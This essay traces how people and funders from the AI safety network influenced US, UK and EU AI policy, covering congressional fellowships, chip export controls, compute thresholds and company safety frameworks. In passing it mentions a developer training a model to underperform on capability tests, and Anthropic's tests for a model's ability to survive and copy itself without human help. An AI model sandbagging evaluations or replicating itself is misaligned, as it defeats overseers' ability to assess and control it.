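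Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors after interviewing several fellows and several people working in US policy. Horizon had placed a little over 50 people by then. All the fellows interviewed felt the programme had affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. The evaluators admitted it was too early to judge the effect on careers. They reported no comparison with similar people who had not become fellows, and they didn't ask whether any fellow had changed a policy. Horizon could measure its effect on careers fairly cheaply by also tracking applicants it narrowly rejected.

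Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, incubated the Horizon fellowship and paid almost $3 million for the first group. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so that gift could have covered more than four years at the same rate.

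Later funding is harder to trace. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money to the charity and then recommend where it should go, so the filings don't identify the original donors. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

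He also said in 2023 that the pay should not be high enough to attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. At the time, the basic salary for a regular fellow was $105,000. Horizon has since added a separate scheme for experienced people who can start work on AI security in the executive branch immediately. It pays between $170,000 and a little over $200,000, and senior fellows get at least $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Most civil servants cannot earn that much, so the second scheme may be better at filling urgent gaps than at producing permanent officials.

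### Senior appointments

Unlike a fellow, who usually works under senior aides, a senior official can decide which options reach the president. Jason Matheny is the clearest example of someone who moved between the network and a senior government post. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before becoming CSET's founding director in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch and $42 million more in 2021. That year Matheny joined the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. He left in 2022 to run RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government.

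Open Philanthropy then gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023, which Matheny could spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity research. In September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but he stepped down within months. RAND called him financially disinterested and said that no funder could influence its findings. The network clearly paid for much of his work outside government, but it is less clear that it got him into government, because a former head of IARPA was an obvious candidate anyway.

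His colleague Jeff Alstott worked with him in the White House and later at RAND. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet; RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. That September he testified in the Senate, and Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had underscored his own fear of AI. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

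In Britain, Jade Leung's career looks much like Matheny's. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, and led governance work at OpenAI. She then joined the government's AI Security Institute and in 2025 also became the prime minister's AI adviser. Ian Hogarth, an investor, warned in a *Financial Times* essay about a race to "God-like AI". Two months later he became chair of the taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute.

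President Trump's second administration chose its senior AI advisers from outside the network. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who took charge of White House AI policy in 2025, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Dean Ball, who drafted much of that year's AI Action Plan, had written against California's SB 1047. No one from the network has held a role in this White House comparable to Matheny's under Biden.

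The junior route remained open, partly because Horizon also works with conservatives. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon also runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), some past participants have gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

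### The chip export controls of 2022

The US limits on chip sales to China are probably the best candidate for a major federal policy that people from the network's institutions helped to make. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make advanced chips to China. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips.

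The rule covered AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 4,992 (312 × 16), and its data link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a link of 400 gigabytes a second. Selling it to them was legal until Commerce dropped the link condition a year later.

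Chips attract people who want to govern AI because training a large model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can design or make them. A government can count chips and withhold them, which is almost impossible with software once someone has copied it. CSET's researchers worked out what this meant for trade policy:

- In December 2019 Saif Khan proposed that the US and its allies restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, so that China would go on depending on imported chips.
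- Carrick Flynn made a similar case in February 2020 and advised against broad controls on AI software.
- Khan and two colleagues mapped the whole semiconductor supply chain in January 2021.
- In June 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues published a study of the Chinese military's purchase records. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify came from American designers.

By then, several people from CSET had moved to the White House. Tarun Chhabra became the National Security Council's senior director for technology in 2021, and Khan joined the council's technology staff. Matheny left the White House for RAND about three months before the rule came out.

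The network only partly passes the first part of the test, which is whether its ideas came before the policy. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons work. The first Trump administration, before Khan's first paper, pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chip-making machines out of China. It also cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. Khan had focused on the machines and preferred to limit chips only for particular users and uses, whereas the 2022 rule covered sales to all of China and set thresholds that his papers had not proposed.

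The second part requires a carrier, and this case has several whose jobs and dates are known. But an administration that already wanted chip controls would also have hired chip experts, so Khan's presence in the White House is only weak evidence that CSET influenced the rule. A draft of the rule that copied a CSET analysis would be much stronger evidence, but the internal drafts are not public.

National security is a strong rival explanation. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human-rights abuses, and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. Members of both parties also wanted to be tougher on China.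 The government would probably have imposed some version of the controls without CSET. CSET's researchers more plausibly affected the details, especially the attention to AI chips and to the few firms that supply chipmaking machines.

It is debatable whether the chip export controls count as an AI safety policy. Many of the people at CSET came from national security and wanted the US to stay ahead. Some safety researchers support the controls because a large American lead might leave time for caution, while others fear that they push China to race harder and make an agreement less likely. Groups with ties to effective altruism also supported the controls. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of that year's new think tanks wanted tighter limits on chip exports.

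At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. The timing suggests he meant the revision that Commerce issued that month, not the original rule. As the head of RAND, he also had an obvious reason to tell his staff that their work mattered.

Trump has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

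Pressure to tighten the rules grew again in the autumn. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping to get chips into China. At the start of December, leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

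### The dispute over privately paid staff

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) was the most influential criticism of the fellowships. Three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. Open Philanthropy stated on its web page that fellows would help draft legislation.

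Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found this inconsistent with an August 2022 document, under which the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. According to the same document, the fellowship welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included that language.

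These facts show that the fellows had access, but Politico also inferred that they were helping to move Congress away from present harms and towards rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that the rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's Altman had called for licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June, which makes a shared commercial plan less likely.

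The offices that answered played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. These replies are weak evidence, because an office would be unlikely to say that an outsider was writing its bills. A senator's interest in AI may also be the reason for a fellow's placement rather than the result of it, since senators who already care about AI are more likely to ask for an AI specialist.

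The Washington Examiner later looked at export controls. Horizon's own profiles showed that one fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips.

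The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, but Banks's office did not answer. The only known link is that the fellow worked in the office the bill came from. Banks was already critical of China. Congress left the act out of that year's final defence bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that hosts alone direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubt both export controls and effective altruism.

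Horizon and Open Philanthropy also pointed out that others had long done the same. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Horizon has some financial ties to such groups, having given $150,000 to the association and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

Industry has used the practice more directly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the contractor running Oak Ridge National Laboratory had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. Alexander chaired the subcommittee that set the laboratory's budget. In 2015 he led a successful effort to exempt such laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending. At the time, the contractor was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year, though POGO could not show that the fellow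 worked on the exemption. About 27% of the 2,014 Senate disclosure forms POGO reviewed did not identify who paid the fellow.

A fellow sponsored by a contractor can help win money for an employer he will probably return to. Horizon, by contrast, sells nothing to the government and wants its fellows to keep working there. Tim Stretton of POGO still sees a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had policy aims and ties to AI companies. Moskovitz has pledged to give any profits from his Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces the financial motive but not the interest in policy. Ethics rules that prohibit a "benefit" to the sponsor are better suited to contractors than to a donor who wants the world to take a danger seriously. Disclosure would help in both cases, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, asked for it.

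Zwetsloot says he would prefer Congress and the agencies to employ their own experts, so that fellowships became unnecessary. Until they do, an office that turns down a Horizon fellow may have to rely on company lobbyists for technical advice.

The companies also recruit from government. Chhabra went to Anthropic after the Biden administration ended. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice group from the effective altruism movement, notes that Paul Christiano, formerly a top government AI official, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic hired former Trump administration officials, and Anthropic gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Through people like these, a lab can get a meeting with a Republican official whether or not anyone from the safety network works in that official's office.

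## From research paper to legal text: the training-compute threshold

A law on the most powerful AI models has to define them, preferably in terms that a company can check before it starts training. In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments for models more powerful than a list of current ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments did not specify who would judge whether a model was more powerful. That October, the president signed an executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). European law and the laws of several American states now include similar thresholds.

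An idea like this often reaches a statute through a series of documents. Researchers publish a measurement, which gives officials something to count, and a policy paper turns it into a proposal. Think-tank staff shorten the proposal into a briefing, testimony or a reply to a public consultation, because few legislative aides have time to read fifty pages. Government lawyers then write a definition, and once one government has adopted it, others can cite it as a precedent. Officials accept this help partly because an aide who borrows a threshold can point to the experts who suggested it or the government that already uses it, instead of having to defend it alone.

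### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), an addition or multiplication of numbers that may have decimals. Both KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, describe FLOPs as operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed rather than the total that the legal thresholds use.

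For a language model, the standard estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

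Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

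A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the training time. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for this model. Its chips could perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and at 40% of that speed they would have performed about 4.4 × 10^25 operations in total. The two methods differ by about a sixth, which matters only for a model close to a threshold.

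### From a measurement to a policy paper

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the largest training runs since 2012. They found that the compute used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown 300,000-fold. They showed that outsiders could compare very different AI systems on a single scale, though they didn't propose a legal threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) reports slower growth over a longer period, four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024.

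The scaling laws of 2020 gave regulators a reason to care about training compute. AI governance researchers added that governments can count chips, the same practical argument that had drawn CSET to them.

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested international oversight above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best available way to decide which models to regulate. Neither proposal is known to have included the number the White House later chose.

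*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed policy paper, came out in July. It had 24 authors, from institutions that included the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both then at Open Philanthropy, for comments. The paper was about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

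They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They therefore wanted governments to intervene before release, with safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly including licences.

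This required a legal definition, and the paper acknowledged that its own was too vague. An appendix considered several ways to make it precise. A regulator could exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe, but a new algorithm or better data might make a supposedly weaker model dangerous. A simpler option was to cover every general model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The paper estimated that this would cost nearly $100 million or more.

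Anderljung and colleagues did not formally recommend this option, but they explained why a legislator might like it. A company can work out its training compute in advance, the rule leaves little room for argument, and anyone who can afford such a training run can also afford to comply. Universities and small firms know they are exempt. This also helps politically, because a rule that covers a handful of rich companies creates fewer opponents than one that covers every programmer.

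### How 10^26 reached the White House

The earliest firmly dated use of the American threshold in advice to the government is in Senate testimony from 19 September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any existing system. The testimony made six recommendations. Two concerned makers of synthetic DNA, and the other four would have made owners of large computing clusters report them, protected models from theft, required independent safety assessments and let companies share information about safety problems without legal risk.

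The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* followed on 30 October 2023. It used a Korean War-era law to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, safety measures and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Commerce could change both thresholds.

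RAND contributed directly to the order, which was the White House action Matheny had mentioned to his staff that month. A Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter from Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cites a Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the threshold. RAND's spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order and took this claim from Politico, so his letter isn't a second independent source.

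The matching number is limited evidence of RAND's influence. Pistillo and colleagues put 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so an official who wanted to exempt every existing model and preferred a round number would probably have chosen it without any advice. For computing clusters, Alstott had suggested reporting those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, but the order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of the best chips then on sale. Somebody in the government evidently revised RAND's ideas or had other advice.

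Cruz also went too far in writing that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review frontier models and suggested that the government could hold back any that were not safe enough. The order required developers to report their own test results and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Alstott also wanted providers to check the identity of anyone who ran a very large computation, but the order's rule for cloud companies covered only foreign customers.

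Even so, the evidence of influence is better here than for the chip export controls. RAND made a specific proposal six weeks before the decision and acknowledged helping with the text. The White House would probably have adopted some compute threshold without RAND, because OpenAI and Microsoft had already endorsed the principle. RAND more plausibly affected which number was chosen and the reporting duties attached to it.

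It is less certain that Alstott took the number from *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper first appeared in July, but its standard text is a revision from 7 November, eight days after the order, so that text can't be used to establish whether the number appeared first in the paper or in the order. The lower number for biological models has no documented author, and it appears in neither Alstott's testimony nor the paper's discussion of thresholds.

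In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order's reporting requirement into a regular duty, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No publicly known model had exceeded 10^26 operations by then. Grok 3, which xAI released the following month, was probably the first to do so.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

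In Europe, the network had to win the argument that the law should cover general-purpose models before anyone discussed a compute threshold. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified systems by purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, but a model like GPT-3, which people could use for almost anything, didn't fit the categories.

The Future of Life Institute raised this problem in its response to the Commission's consultation that August, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It argued that if only the companies using a model had legal duties, small firms would be responsible for flaws that only the developer could find or fix. It employed staff to make this case in Brussels and published papers on general-purpose AI. It also built a website and newsletter about the Act that became a common reference for people following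 the negotiations. This influence is less visible than a proposal, but busy officials who rely on a campaign group's summary of a law have some reason to listen to the group's opinion of it.

The member states' first response disappointed the institute. A compromise text from November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt their developers from duties under the Act. France, which led the negotiations among governments in the first half of 2022, proposed real obligations. The governments kept a softer version in the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. They had negotiated that text before most of the public had heard of such models, so ChatGPT can't be the reason they took up the subject, though it helps explain why the subject remained in the negotiations.

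American companies lobbied to keep the duties on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, which TIME published the next year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. When the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models" in June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies signed a letter warning that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

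The most serious challenge came that November, when France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two of Europe's few developers of large models, had lobbied against the rules, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. According to CSIS, national governments had been reluctant from the outset to regulate these developers. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to save the rules, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

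Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to carry "systemic risk", and their developers must also:

- evaluate the model,
- assess and reduce its risks,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect it against cyberattacks.

A company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold without a new law.

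Nobody has publicly documented who chose 10^25. CSIS reports that the American order became a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were working on this chapter at about the same time. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the CSIS report, advised the European Parliament in those negotiations, so this is closer to a first-hand account than most. The negotiators probably went below the American threshold of 10^26 because they wanted the Act to cover existing models. At 10^26 it would have covered none, while at 10^25 it covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The campaign group PauseAI also proposes 10^25, but the version of its proposal that researchers usually cite dates from 2024, after the negotiators had agreed.

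The Future of Life Institute therefore has a good claim to have raised the question early, but there is no documented evidence that the number came from it. It also had allies who disliked much of the AI safety network. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a call to keep general-purpose AI in the Act. More than 50 researchers and organisations signed it, including well-known critics of the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Their arguments alone might have persuaded an official to keep general-purpose AI in the Act.

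### Does compute measure danger?

Some of the scientific objection to thresholds came from people who had helped develop the idea. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's non-profit research division, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, though not every co-author endorsed every claim in it. In July 2024 she published a critique of compute thresholds, from which KSL quotes her view that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

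One reason is that algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better methods for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, developers could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with one-sixteenth as many, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The rate is an average with a wide margin of error, but any steady improvement eventually makes a fixed threshold too high to cover the capabilities it was meant to cover.

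The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in January 2025 and was one of the year's most discussed models, but its training compute was well below both thresholds. Its base model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's further training added relatively little.

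Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Pistillo and colleagues found that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a five- to thirty-fold increase in training compute. Some of these techniques make the model do more work at run time, for example by reasoning at length or producing many answers and selecting the best. This run-time work does not count towards a training threshold. The European Act does count fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data before release, but the industry still has no agreed standard for measuring the total.

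Some dangerous models are small from the beginning. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. It needed far less compute than a large language model. The order's lower threshold for biological models was meant to cover such specialised systems, but it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data is biological.

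Critics also call the numbers arbitrary, and the wide range in the network's own proposals supports that criticism. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed AI treaties and found suggested thresholds for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to any compute limit, asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model of 10^26 operations. The American order allowed such a model but required the company to report it.

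Defenders of the threshold usually reply that it is only a first filter. It determines which developers must test for dangerous capabilities, and the tests then show whether a model has them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accepted that the numbers don't capture exactly what regulators want, but told the Associated Press that this was a poor argument for doing nothing. Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case. They argue that a company can't use capability tests to find out before training whether a law will apply to it, that different testers can reach different results, and that a developer that wants its model to fail a test can train it to do badly. Three of the four authors work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the other at RAND, so this defence comes from the same circle as the original proposal.

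A compute threshold can still work as a filter even though some large models may be harmless, because wrongly including one only leads to some testing and paperwork. The complaint about small dangerous models still stands, since they pass through the filter without any test. A regulator needs another way to bring them under the law, such as the Commission's power to designate a model. Frequent revision would also help. Lennart Heim, the RAND co-author, and Leonie Koessler have suggested reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months, though the European threshold was still 10^25 in June 2026.

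### Copying and changing the definition

The American order was revoked, but its wording survives in California law. The order covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed, used the same words, and so does the state's 2025 law, SB 53. Counting integer operations, which use whole numbers, prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. Neither Alstott nor Anderljung and his colleagues had used the order's phrase. Drafters working independently might choose the same round number but would be unlikely to write the same unusual twelve words, so the match is strong evidence that California copied the order.

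State legislators then added tests based on money, which CSIS compares:

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Over 10^25 | None | Law |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Training compute cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue of $500 million | Law |
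| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue of $500 million | Law, in effect from 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Over 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue of $500 million | Proposed |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | Over $5 million for the model and $100 million in a year | Proposed |

A cost test accounts for the falling price of compute. As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, and a fixed compute threshold would eventually apply to firms the legislators meant to leave alone. A revenue test protects small firms more directly, but it can miss a dangerous developer that has no customers yet. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under a revenue test, a company like that could train a very large model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

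Michigan's bill, by contrast, is meant to cover cheap models from developers that spend heavily overall. CSIS thinks this provision was aimed at DeepSeek, whose R1 reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the experiments behind it cost far more. An earlier version of New York's bill covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. New York dropped that clause and adopted California's test.

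The network also took part in this revision. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of experts. In its comments on their draft, LawAI preferred thresholds that combine compute with other measures to ones based only on the developer, and asked for definitions that officials could update quickly. SB 53 does combine compute with revenue, but its compute threshold can change only if the legislature amends the law. The combination is weak evidence of LawAI's influence, because SB 1047 had already combined two tests and start-ups had their own reasons to want an exemption.

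CSIS attributes much of the similarity between American and European rules to people who worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research who had publicly supported SB 1047, chaired a group that wrote part of the European code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair in the European process and co-wrote the California report. Many of the same civil society groups, some with money from the same philanthropies, argued with the same few AI companies on both continents.

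All these laws depend on information that developers increasingly keep to themselves. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true figures are probably higher, because leading companies now seldom publish the parameter and token counts that the formula needs. An outsider could quickly check Meta's position relative to the thresholds, but for most of the newest models a regulator has to ask the company.

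## From company promise to state law: safety frameworks

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. Most laws that use one require those developers to have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the summer of 2023, no AI company had published a safety framework. By the end of 2025, California and New York required one by law, and in the European Union it had become the standard way to comply with the AI Act. The original idea also included a promise to stop development if protections fell behind, but no American state requires that promise.

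### The original if-then rule

The idea came from ARC Evals, the testing group that now calls itself METR. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy with five parts:

1. The developer names the test results that would make it unsafe to go on building more capable models.
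2. It names the protections that each dangerous capability requires.
3. It tests often enough to catch early warnings.
4. If a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, the developer pauses.
5. Outsiders can check that the developer has kept its word, and it doesn't rewrite the policy in a hurry.

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer could not put the model to use unless it could stop users, including its own staff, from getting this help. A thief who copied the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could remove the safeguards, so the developer would also have to stop developing models with that ability unless it had enough security to prevent such theft.

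METR hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe would get a pause if the tests found warning signs, and those who thought the fear premature would see development continue if the tests found none. The approach depends on good tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was very new. A bad test could miss a real danger or raise constant false alarms.

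Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are still too unreliable for those abilities to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a level.

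The policy included a safety margin because a dangerous ability might appear between two tests. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If a model narrowly avoided a warning, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities with enough confidence.

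Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals for the idea in its policy, even though the policy came out a week before METR's post. Six weeks later, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, again attributed the idea to the Alignment Research Center. This testimony deserves more weight than most because a company has little reason to give away credit for a policy it is proud of. Amodei also said that he had devised the safety levels himself and had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months. The if-then rule therefore came from a research group in the network, and Anthropic turned it into something a company could use.

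### From Bletchley to Seoul and Brussels

METR presented these policies as practice for later regulation, and politicians were already interested. In its post, METR mentions consultations with "several parties", and a note to that phrase cites a speech by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. The senator was almost certainly Scott Wiener, who announced an outline of an AI safety bill that month and later wrote SB 53. This suggests that the researchers reached Wiener without going through a company, though the note doesn't show what they told him.

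The British government promoted its own version before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed it and repeated the pledge to pause. At the summit, Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. METR had just edited its post to make the same point more clearly, after readers worried that governments might settle for voluntary promises.

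OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul. There the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to a common set of commitments. The commitments, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a framework by the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

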